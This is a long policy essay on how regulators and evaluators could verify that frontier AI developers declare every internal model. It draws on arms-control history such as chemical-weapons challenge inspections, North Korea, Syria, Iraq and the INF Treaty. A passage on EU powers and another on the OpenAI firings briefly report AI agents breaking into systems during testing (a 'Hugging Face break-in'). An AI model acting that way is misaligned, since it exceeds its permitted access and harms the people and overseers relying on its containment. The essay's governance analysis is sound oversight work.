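These rights to describe the limits of the work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency", are the best feature of the OpenAI agreements. Transluce will likewise publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside the company's management will read its findings on internal-only models. The public report will leave out those models, which are the ones that most need an inventory.

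### Which government looks first

Governments also test unreleased models, and the United States has asked for its own agencies to test them before Britain's AI Security Institute does. The request fits Coe and Vaynman's argument, since testing a model that can find unknown flaws in an operating system reveals something about national strength, even to an ally.

For an inventory, whether the two governments compare what they received matters more than the order. If a company gives each government the hash of the model it provides, they can check whether they tested the same version without sharing any results. If the versions differ, the second government to test can ask what changed. But if the first government kept a model's existence secret, the second would know no more about it than the public.

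### The models nobody asked about

The pilots test claims about selected models, and none of these evaluators appears to have checked that a company had shown it every model.

All ten items on METR's checklist concern "the model" under review, and none covers whether the company has others. This was reasonable for judging a report about particular models, but a review that follows the checklist can miss a stronger model the company is already using. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted text of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. When METR (2026) published its review in March 2026, Anthropic's staff had been using the stronger Mythos Preview for more than two weeks.

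The four-company project came closer, because METR set out to examine each company's most capable internal model. Calling a model the most capable is a claim about every model the company has. METR could compare that claim with what the companies disclosed about their use of AI, but a company that withheld its best model could have withheld the usage figures too. Similarly, readers of Anthropic's August report know about Model 2 only because the company chose to mention it, and they can't tell whether there are other models it didn't mention.

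Evaluators could start testing for completeness by adding a question to the checklist they already use: "Does anyone here train, use or store a model at least as capable as this one that you have not told us about?" A company hiding a model would then have to lie in writing, whereas today it only has to stay silent. If all its staff could read the answer, as METR requested for the existing checklist, everyone who worked with the hidden model would know the company had lied.

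Interviews would help find undeclared models if the evaluator chose whom to interview. If 5% of technical staff know about an undeclared model and would admit it when asked, one interview with a randomly chosen employee has a 5% chance of revealing it, and 15 interviews have a 54% chance. These odds don't apply to volunteers or company-approved interviewees, because the company can exclude the employees who would reveal the model.

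An evaluator with an employee's account could also look at the menu of models that staff choose from, search the internal code for model names, and ask the company about any that are missing from the declaration. This would take a few days, and the evaluator would only need to publish the number of names that the company could not explain. The search would almost certainly find a model that thousands of staff use every day, but it would miss a carefully hidden project, since companies can keep secrets from most of their own employees.

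## Challenge inspections, whistleblowers and penalties

Suppose an engineer tells a regulator that her company is running a powerful model it never declared. The next scheduled inspection is ten weeks away, and the company could delete the model before then. The regulator needs a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection that someone demands because they suspect a violation.

Routine inspections are scheduled visits to sites that the inspected party has declared. Inspectors carried out 6,600 routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention between April 1997 and October 2017 (Greengarden 2020, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). No member of the convention has ever requested a challenge inspection.

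The nearest equivalent to a challenge inspection in nuclear safeguards is the special inspection, which the IAEA itself requests when it concludes that it can't learn enough from a state's declarations and routine visits. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only another member state can demand a challenge inspection, so one government has to accuse another in public.

### The hours in Article IX

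Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any place under another member's jurisdiction or control. Members can make any number of requests, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The requesting state must name the site and provide "all appropriate information" behind its suspicion.

A request for a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the treaty organisation's 41-member Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours. To do so, three-quarters of all members, or 31, must find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part, so if both sit on the council, 31 of the other 39 members would have to vote to stop the inspection. Abstaining or staying away therefore has the same effect as voting to let it go ahead.

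The steps after that come from *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex. The table shows the slowest timetable it allows for an undeclared site if the host gets the minimum notice and disputes the boundary of the area to inspect. The timetable's end point comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a guide for American companies.

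| Hours after notice | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The accused state learns which site the inspectors want to see |
| 12 | The inspectors land in the country |
| 24 | The host must start recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 | The host must propose another boundary if it rejects the requested one |
| 48 | The inspectors reach the site and start watching the exits themselves |
| 120 | The inspectors get inside |
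| 204 | The inspection ends, after at most 84 hours |

At a declared site with an undisputed boundary, the inspectors get in after 39 hours at the latest.

A violator therefore has up to five days to clean up, and for the first two days only the violator monitors the exits. Asada (2006), in *The Challenge Inspection System of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, calls it "utterly meaningless" to have a state that means to hide evidence monitor its own exits. But he cites experts who think five days is tolerable for chemical weapons, because modern equipment can find traces in a reaction vessel even after extensive cleaning.

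The annex lets inspectors search vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their private cars. This rule would ruin the procedure for AI because, although no one could carry out a tonne of nerve agent on their person, an engineer could carry out a trillion-weight model on a drive.

### Why nobody has asked

Mathews (2006) recalls in *The First Review Conference of the CWC* that when negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, some people expected at least three or four requests for challenge inspections a year. No country has made one. The threat of inspection may have deterred cheating, but that doesn't easily explain why the United States never requested an inspection in Iran, even though it told the convention's first review conference in 2003 that Iran had stockpiled blister, blood and choking agents.

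Asada gives four reasons why the United States might have chosen not to request an inspection of Iran. Inspectors might find nothing, and the public would then believe a guilty state was innocent. Iran might retaliate by requesting an inspection of an American site, which would be awkward because American law lets the president refuse inspections on national security grounds and the treaty does not. The request might reveal how the United States had obtained its information. The United States might also have had wider diplomatic reasons not to request an inspection.

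Greengarden thinks states could overcome most of these obstacles. Several states could request an inspection together to spread the risk of retaliation, and they could rely on public evidence such as videos instead of secret intelligence. If inspectors found nothing, the same states could ask again. He wanted the United States to try this over Syria. But repeated failures would make each new request harder to justify.

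Another explanation, from *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), is that challenge inspections go unused when the violator has a great power as its patron. Busch and Pilat instead fault the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate for not using all their tools. The reviewer of their book (NDU Press, 2018) replies that the inspectorates can't go much further than their members wish. The criticism seems misplaced for the chemical weapons inspectorate, which has no power to start a challenge inspection.

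States also disagree about what a challenge inspection is for. Britain argued that inspections deter violations only if they happen reasonably often, and wanted to make them more routine. India replied that entering another's house should not be "a casual, routine, repetitive activity". Several governments think a state must ask for an explanation before requesting an inspection, although the treaty says only that it should do so "whenever possible".

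Asada's reasons seem the most convincing for Iran, and the patron explanation fits Syria better.

Two proposals address the reluctance to accuse. Asada points to the "complementary access" in the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which inspectors can use without alleging a violation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would have an AI treaty trigger inspections automatically when monitoring showed an anomaly in computing. With an automatic trigger, nobody has to make an accusation, but somebody still has to set the threshold. If inspections were triggered when unexplained computing reached 5% of the total, an honest developer with poor records might face one every quarter.

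### North Korea's 90 grams

The IAEA has formally demanded a special inspection against a state's will only once, in North Korea. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. In its first declaration to the IAEA that May, it reported that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly a hundredth of what a bomb needs, from damaged fuel rods in a single experiment in 1990.

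Inspectors visited the Yongbyon nuclear complex and swabbed equipment in the plant where the work had taken place. The particles they collected worked as a clock. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 every 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the clock restarts at zero each time. After *t* years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is about:

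2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

The ratio is 5% one year after separation, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all the samples should have had about the same ratio. Instead, the ratios indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also had a different composition from the plutonium North Korea had presented, so there was probably more plutonium elsewhere.

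American satellite photographs showed two sites near the complex that appeared to hold nuclear waste, one of them hidden under earth and newly planted trees. Samples from the sites could have shown how much fuel North Korea had processed. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear work. The agency's board looked at the photographs and gave North Korea a month to comply.

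On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. The board found it in violation on 1 April and referred the case to the UN Security Council. In May, the Council called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

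In spring 1994, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor. Inspectors had asked to set some aside, because a rod's radioactivity and position in the reactor would together show how long it had been there. North Korea mixed the rods up, which destroyed most of that evidence.

Under a deal with the United States that October, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal put off the full accounting for years, and the inspectors never examined the two waste sites. After the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

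The measurements caught a false declaration within months, but everything that depended on North Korea's consent failed. Refusing the inspection harmed North Korea less than the inspection might have, and it even gained something by negotiating over the refusal. In the deal's defense, it stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, which no inspection of old waste would have done.

Romania's case went much more smoothly. In 1992 its new government invited the IAEA to carry out a special inspection, which confirmed that the communist regime had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. The board reported this to the Security Council for information only. The amount was tiny, and the new government had no reason to protect those who had broken the rules. A company's new management, or a buyer that found an undeclared model after a takeover, might be in the same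 position. A regulator could encourage them to invite inspections by promising leniency.

### Twelve hours to delete a model

A developer could destroy or move the evidence in a small fraction of the time Article IX allows. The figures below are for a one-terabyte model.

| Action | Speed assumed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the key to an encrypted file | One command | Under a second |
| Send the file to another data centre | 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
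| Overwrite the file | 1 gigabyte a second | 17 minutes |
| Copy the file to a portable drive | 500 megabytes a second | 33 minutes |

The developer could send 54 such models over that one connection in the 12 hours before the inspectors land, and 540 by the time they got inside. Shortening the notice to an hour would barely help, because it could still send four. Even an inspector who arrived with no notice would be delayed at the entrance. Inspectors would also find nothing useful on a disk the developer had overwritten, whereas a reaction vessel can retain traces of the chemicals made in it.

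The evidence therefore has to exist, outside the developer's control, before anyone sends a notice. Each way of hiding the model calls for a different record:

- If the developer deletes the weights, inspectors need an earlier log of the model's training and use. The nightly ledger described earlier would fix the log's content, but a hash can't restore a log that the developer has destroyed, so somebody else must keep a full copy.
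- If the developer moves the weights, inspectors need a record of large transfers out of the building, from devices on the network cables.
- If the developer claims that it lost the logs in an accident, inspectors need a rule on what to conclude from the gap.

The outside copy could be encrypted so that its keeper cannot read it. The developer would hold one part of the key and a court or regulator would hold the other, and inspectors would decrypt only the records from the weeks in question. A developer could still block access by withholding its part, but the inspectors would know it had done so.

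In American civil courts, a party that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records. If it destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge may tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to that party. An AI regime could adopt the same presumption. It would also need a fixed retention period, because a duty to preserve logs that began with notice of an inspection would not cover those already deleted.

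With those records in place, a challenge inspection could run like this:

| Time after notice | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | The regulator notifies the developer and the keeper of the logs together, and the developer's storage software stops deleting files |
| 15 minutes | The developer confirms the stop and commits to its current logs |
| 1 hour | An inspector already based at the company checks that the stop is working |
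| 12 hours | The other inspectors arrive and compare the two copies of the logs |
| 36 hours | The developer has shielded unrelated secrets, and the inspectors examine the systems in question |

The stop on deletions would be inexpensive. A training run that saves 300 one-terabyte checkpoints over 90 days adds 3.3 terabytes a day, which would fill about $150 worth of drives at the retail price quoted earlier. Data centre storage costs more, but the total would still be trivial for a frontier developer.

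The developer's own staff would run that software and could bypass it, so the outside copy of the logs is the more important protection. Neither would help if the hidden model had always run on chips that the logging system did not cover. Inspectors would then have to rely again on counting chips and looking for unexplained power use.

The 84 hours inside might also be too short. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports lessons from British practice inspections at government sites, including that "every second counts" and that teams should follow audit trails and look for anomalies. In those exercises, the hosts could offer some form of access to every building, however sensitive. This is encouraging for AI, because companies will probably claim that some of their systems are too secret for anyone to see.

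### How a company differs from a state

North Korea could refuse an inspection because nobody had the power to enforce one, but a company is subject to the courts of the country where it operates. If an American chemical company refuses to admit inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Bureau of Industry and Security helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant. The company must also answer a written request for clarification within five working days. It can fight a warrant or subpoena in court, which takes time, but it can't withdraw from the law on three months' notice, as a state can from some treaties. It could move abroad, but it would be hard to move thousands of staff and several large data centres quietly.

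Company officers can also go to prison. Under US federal law, knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency carries up to five years, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20. These laws apply to federal matters, so a false summary sent only to California's emergency office would not normally violate the false-statement law. A state could close this gap by requiring a named officer to sign the inventory under penalty of perjury. The officer would then have a personal reason to ask the engineers whether the inventory was complete.

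Securities law provides another check. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and American law makes a company liable for material falsehoods in such a filing and for omissions that make it misleading. Directors and the officers who sign the filing can also be liable, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. But a company does not have to tell investors about every model, so the law would help mainly if a hidden model made the filing's claims about the company's best model or its risks untrue.

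Two of the reasons states avoid challenge inspections mostly don't apply when the target is a company. A developer can't retaliate by inspecting the regulator, and the regulator doesn't need an ally's permission. But a developer can still have a patron, because a government that sees it as a national asset may not want its own regulator to find anything wrong.

The risk of exposing a source also remains, because the source may be an employee. If inspectors arrive a week after an engineer complained to her manager, the company will guess who called them. Britain's case for frequent inspections is stronger for AI developers than it was for states. If a regulator made five random short-notice visits for every one prompted by a tip, a company could infer only a one-in-six chance that a tip had prompted any given visit.

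### What the EU can demand

The European Commission has the strongest powers that any regulator has used or threatened to use on frontier developers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let it demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. If those are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code. It can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

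Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They apply to providers that break the underlying rules, refuse access, or supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A provider therefore risks as large a fine for refusing access as for being caught breaking the rules, whereas North Korea had less to lose by refusing inspection than by being caught. But the provisions on evaluating models do not mention searching a company's premises, and the Commission has to know that a model exists before it can ask to evaluate it.

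According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The plan follows the break-ins by both companies' agents during testing. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers such tests. If that view prevails, the Commission may also lack power over much of what an inventory of internal models would cover.

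### Staff who report

Employees may be the best source of information about a hidden model. Suppose each person who knows about the model has an independent chance *q* of reporting it within a year. The table gives the chance that at least one of them does, using the same formula as for sampling requests.

| People who know | Each has a 2% chance of reporting | Each has a 0.5% chance of reporting |
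|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 10% |
| 200 | 98% | 63% |

People in the same team influence each other, so the real figures could be quite different. But the table shows why retaliation matters. If a company frightens its staff enough to cut *q* from 2% to 0.5%, a small secret project is much less likely to be exposed.

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over them or the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

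These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who keeps a secret model's servers running would probably not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects all employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to list their models, so failing to disclose one may not be a breach. New York's RAISE Act appears to have no whistleblower section, so staff there would rely on the state's general labour law, which has similar limits. Requiring developers to declare every model would protect more employees without any change to the whistleblower rules.

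OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, shows another gap. OpenAI first said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The researchers then published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups.

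The three fired researchers and OpenAI give sharply different accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and according to the letter he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

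OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. It did not say publicly what information the three had shared. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also answered the letter in an internal memo.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. The researchers may have broken a reasonable rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because of what they were working on. Nothing public suggests they were reporting an undeclared model. But the researchers fear the affair has discouraged colleagues from speaking freely, and it could have done so even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

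SB 53 protects employees who report to certain recipients, but METR, as a private organisation, does not seem to be one of them, even when the developer has invited it in. An employee who tells an evaluator too much may have less protection than one who writes to the attorney general. The simplest remedy would be for each agreement with an evaluator to state what staff may tell it without permission, and for the law to treat those conversations as protected reports.

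### What a lie costs

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational offender compares the gain from a crime with the expected punishment. For a hidden model, the threat deters a developer if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from hiding

The chance of detection here has to include the chance that the regulator can prove its case. SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. RAISE sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

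Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. OpenAI's reported revenue for the quarter was $10 billion, or $1 million about every 13 minutes.

Nobody knows how much hiding a model is worth to a company. Suppose it is worth $100 million, or about 13 hours of Anthropic's revenue. That seems low, since a hidden model could keep a company months ahead of its rivals. The last column shows how likely detection must be for each maximum fine to deter a company from hiding a model at that value.

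| Penalty | Maximum fine | Time for Anthropic to take in that much | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, or a first RAISE violation | $1 million | 8 minutes | Cannot deter |
| RAISE, later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes | Cannot deter |
| EU, 3% of $5.6 billion | $168 million | 22 hours | 60% |
| EU, 3% of $68 billion | $2.04 billion | 11 days | 5% |

The two EU rows differ because the fine depends on turnover in the previous financial year, which for a fast-growing company can be much lower than its current revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, or $5.6 billion annualized, and a year later the annualized figure was $68 billion.

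If the chance of detection were one in ten, the larger EU fine would have an expected cost of $204 million, enough to deter the developer, but the smaller one's expected cost of $17 million would be too low. California would have to prove 1,000 separate violations for its expected penalties to match the developer's gain from hiding the model at those odds. If hiding the model were worth $1 billion, even the larger EU fine would deter the developer only if the chance of detection were at least about 49%.

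Besides being fined, a developer caught lying could lose customers, government contracts and staff, and its officers might face prosecution. For a company about to sell shares, the damage to its reputation could easily exceed $1 million. These consequences probably deter large developers more than the state fines do, but they are hard to predict and mostly affect companies with good reputations.

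Raising the chance of detection may be easier than raising the fines. US securities regulators pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money they collect in large cases. SB 53 offers no such reward, and 30% of its maximum fine would be only $300,000. Few senior engineers at frontier developers would risk their careers for that amount, since Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that they may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year. By contrast, a tenth of the larger EU fine would be $204 million.

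Very large penalties may discourage a developer from disclosing an honest mistake in its inventory. A regulator could fine developers little or nothing for errors they correct before an inspection, and reserve the highest fines for destroying logs, refusing access or punishing whistleblowers.

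## How declaration regimes broke down

North Korea's false declaration was unusual because inspectors exposed it within months. Other false declarations lasted for years, and some regimes collapsed without anyone proving that a declaration was false. The main failures fall into six kinds.

| Kind of failure | Cases | What outsiders lacked |
|---|---|---|
| False or partial declaration | Syria, Libya | A way to find what the list left out |
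| Ban without verification | Soviet biological weapons | Any right to check |
| Absence that nobody could prove | Iraq | Records of what the state had destroyed |
| Dispute that no procedure could settle | INF Treaty | An agreed test and somebody to judge it |
| Political withdrawal | New START, conventional forces in Europe | A partner willing to go on |
| Lost continuity of knowledge | Iran | An unbroken record since the last count |

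### Lists that left things out

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, less than a month after a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. It declared 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. By July 2018 inspectors had verified the destruction of all the declared chemicals and all 27 declared production facilities.

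Since 2014 the inspectors had also been asking what was missing from Syria's first declaration. OPCW's *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), a ten-year review, lists what Syria added in 17 amendments, including a production facility, four research sites, research on five more chemical warfare agents, and several thousand munitions. One of the research sites was the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, the state agency central to the weapons programme.

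Syria often said the original documents did not exist or could not be obtained. Inspectors had to rely on interviews and samples, and Syrian officials sat in on every interview. Some explanations were hard to believe. Al-Bab (2020), a website on Arab politics, reports Syria's claim that it had used up 15 tonnes of nerve agent and 70 tonnes of mustard agent in research. From April 2021 Syria refused a visa to the inspectors' lead technical expert, and the formal consultations stopped. Two years later the inspectors still could not account for several hundred tonnes of agents and ingredients.

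Syria's continued use of chemical weapons was the best evidence that it had hidden something. Investigators held it responsible for a sarin attack in April 2017, more than a year after inspectors had verified the destruction of the last declared chemicals. An undeclared AI model might also be detected through its effects, for example if a company's research moved faster than seemed possible with its declared models. Unlike a sarin attack, however, faster research could have an innocent explanation, and the company could attribute it to good researchers.

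The Syrian government fell in December 2024, and its successor invited the inspectors in. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that more than 100 locations may have been involved in chemical weapons work, besides the 26 Syria had declared. In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. By early June the new government had also handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, although the old government had said for years that it had few to offer.

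In June 2026 Syria's new government declared another production facility, two storage sites and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to a machine transcript of a Security Council meeting (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. In early November they identified what they believe is more equipment from the chemical weapons programme, according to an article for the Syrian state news agency (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

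Even a government with nothing to hide may be unable to complete its declaration. After Syria's new government took over, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the army opened an investigation. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he did not believe the country would ever have "a 100-percent accurate declaration".

Libya hid much less. It joined the convention in January 2004, a few weeks after Muammar Gaddafi renounced nuclear and chemical weapons, and declared 24.7 tonnes of mustard agent and 3,563 empty bombs. It had destroyed about 13.5 tonnes of the agent when its equipment broke down in February 2011, at about the time the uprising against Gaddafi began. On 1 November 2011, the transitional government declared a stock that Gaddafi had concealed, according to IDSA's *2011 Libyan Disclosures*.

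Arms Control Association's *Libya Finishes Destroying Mustard Agent* puts the new total at 26.3 tonnes of mustard agent, so Gaddafi had left out about 1.6 tonnes, or 6%. The omitted stock included the ready-to-fire weapons. Libya Herald's *Libya destroys all useable chemical weapons* (2014) reports that the last items destroyed included 517 artillery shells and eight bombs loaded with mustard agent, and that many came from the undeclared stock. A developer could similarly declare 94% of its models and leave out the helpful-only versions.

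A partial declaration is probably the failure most likely to recur with an AI developer. Leaving a model off a list takes no effort, and the developer controls most of the documents that would reveal the omission. The developer may also control the interviews, as Syria did. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research already limits free conversation to employees the company has approved.

However, a company would probably find it harder to hide a model than Syria or Libya found it to hide chemical weapons. Both countries' hidden stocks came to light after a government fell, which is rare. A company's secrets can come out when employees change jobs, the company changes owners, or a lawsuit opens its files. A Syrian chemist who talked to inspectors risked his life, whereas an American engineer mostly risks her career. Governments can also keep inspectors out by refusing them visas, which a company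 cannot do.

In an agreement between states, a government could submit a false declaration without lying. It would have to compile its list of models from its companies' reports, so a company's false report to its own government could also deceive the foreign one. The government might also prefer not to question its companies closely, so that it could sign the list in good faith.

### A ban that nobody could check

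The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon began to greatly expand its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made vaccines and other medicines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected otherwise, but the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and formal complaints under it could go only to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. In 1994 the biologist Matthew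 Meselson and his colleagues published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the leak.

The annual reports members began exchanging in 1987 did not help, because the Soviet reports left out the weapons programme. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit each other's sites, but the arrangement lapsed within a few years, before visitors had entered Russia's military laboratories. Talks on a proper inspection system for all members collapsed in 2001. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial confidentiality, which are likely to arise over AI models too.

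Today's rules for AI developers are more like this convention than like the arms treaties with inspectors, because nobody checks the summaries that companies send to California. But a developer cannot veto action by the attorney general, and a false summary is illegal even if nobody is likely to discover it.

The danger is greater between states. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were running a secret biological weapons programme. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. If two governments promised to declare their companies' strongest models and neither could check, each would have reason to assume the other was cheating and to cheat as well. The promise might then be worse than no agreement, because it would also reassure everyone else.

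### Weapons that Iraq could not prove it had destroyed

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give a "full, final and complete disclosure" of its banned weapons. Iraq submitted several, and each one had to correct the one before. For four years it denied having made any biological weapons.

Inspectors used a material balance to disprove Iraq's denial that it had produced biological agents. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients laboratories use to grow bacteria, in 1988. Iraq said the media were for hospital tests, but its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the imports would have lasted them almost two centuries. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but denied putting them into weapons.

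In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. It also led inspectors to a chicken farm, where they found boxes containing more than half a million pages of documents. Iraq said Kamel had hidden them there.

Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons. This claim was broadly true but received much less attention. Iraq had secretly destroyed much of its stock in the summer of 1991, without inspectors present, and had kept few usable records. It had first hidden weapons and then hidden the evidence that it had destroyed them, so its later denials sounded like its earlier, false ones.

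Discrepancies in Iraq's weapons declarations remained unresolved. One Iraqi air force document indicated that Iraq had dropped 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared. The missing bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent. In December 2002 Iraq submitted another declaration, about 12,000 pages long, which explained few of the discrepancies. Inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months and found some banned missiles and a few empty chemical warheads, but no stockpile. Hans Blix, who led the inspections, warned that unaccounted-for weapons did not necessarily exist. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003.

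The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and reported in 2004 that there were no stockpiles. American troops later came across about 5,000 old chemical munitions, made before 1991 and mostly corroded. Iraq's declaration was therefore still incomplete in 2003, but Iraq was not hiding the active arsenal that the invading governments had described.

Inspections could not quickly establish whether a hidden stock existed. Suppose a government is 80% sure that one exists, and that each round of inspections would have a 50% chance of finding it. One round that finds nothing lowers the probability to 67% (0.4 ÷ 0.6), and six lower it to about 6%. For a model on a copied disk, a round might have only a 1% chance of success. Six empty rounds would then lower the probability only from 80% to 79%, so an innocent party would gain almost nothing by letting the inspectors in.

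A developer could easily end up in Iraq's position. If it deleted an undeclared model and its logs in a panic, then confessed a year later, it could not prove that no copy survived. Presuming the worst when records are missing, as the previous section suggested inspectors might, would have been wrong in Iraq. A safer rule would punish the loss of the logs and give inspectors wider access, without treating the loss as proof that the model still exists.

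A company that was mistakenly suspected would face a fine or an order to stop using some models, and a court could review either. Two states would have no such court, and a government that already wanted to end an agreement, or to justify attacking a rival's data centres, could keep asking for proof that no one can provide. Daley describes similar tactics in the nuclear test ban talks, where opponents of a ban pointed out that a test in a large underground cavity would produce a weaker signal. This was a real problem, but the opponents assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat and demanded that verification rule out every remaining possibility. He recommends that the parties test methods of evasion together before a dispute, with error ranges and a panel that both sides trust.

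### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range that the INF Treaty prohibited. Russia denied it and asked for details. The United States gave few in public because they might have revealed how its intelligence agencies had obtained them. In late 2017 it identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia then acknowledged the missile existed but said its range complied with the treaty.

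Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained the accusation in November 2018. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile at long range from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Coats said Russia had done this and had then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher on land, over a distance of less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile that could fly further than the treaty allowed.

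In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers and journalists a launcher and the missile's container, and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres, 20 short of the range the treaty banned. American officials stayed away because a static display could not establish how far the missile flew. Russia made its own accusations, including that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. A joint commission existed to handle such disputes, but it could decide nothing without both governments' agreement. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, as planned, and had never covered flight range. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

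The public evidence favours the American account, and NATO's members endorsed it. But nobody had the authority to rule on the dispute, and no inspection acceptable to both governments could have resolved it.

Disputes like this would be common with AI models because many of the facts depend on definitions. A developer might say that a training run used 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under California's threshold, while the state estimated 1.1 × 10²⁶ from power records. Or it could train a model in two stages under different project names, with each stage below the threshold. A judge could settle either case after hearing experts from both sides, though the decision might be wrong on the technical facts.

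Two states would need to agree in advance on who measures the run, how, and whose figure counts if the results differ. They would also have to decide how to use secret evidence. If an intelligence agency learned of an undeclared Chinese or American model from a source inside the company, the details that would convince others would also expose the source. The agencies that tracked the 9M729 missile faced the same problem.

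### Partners that left

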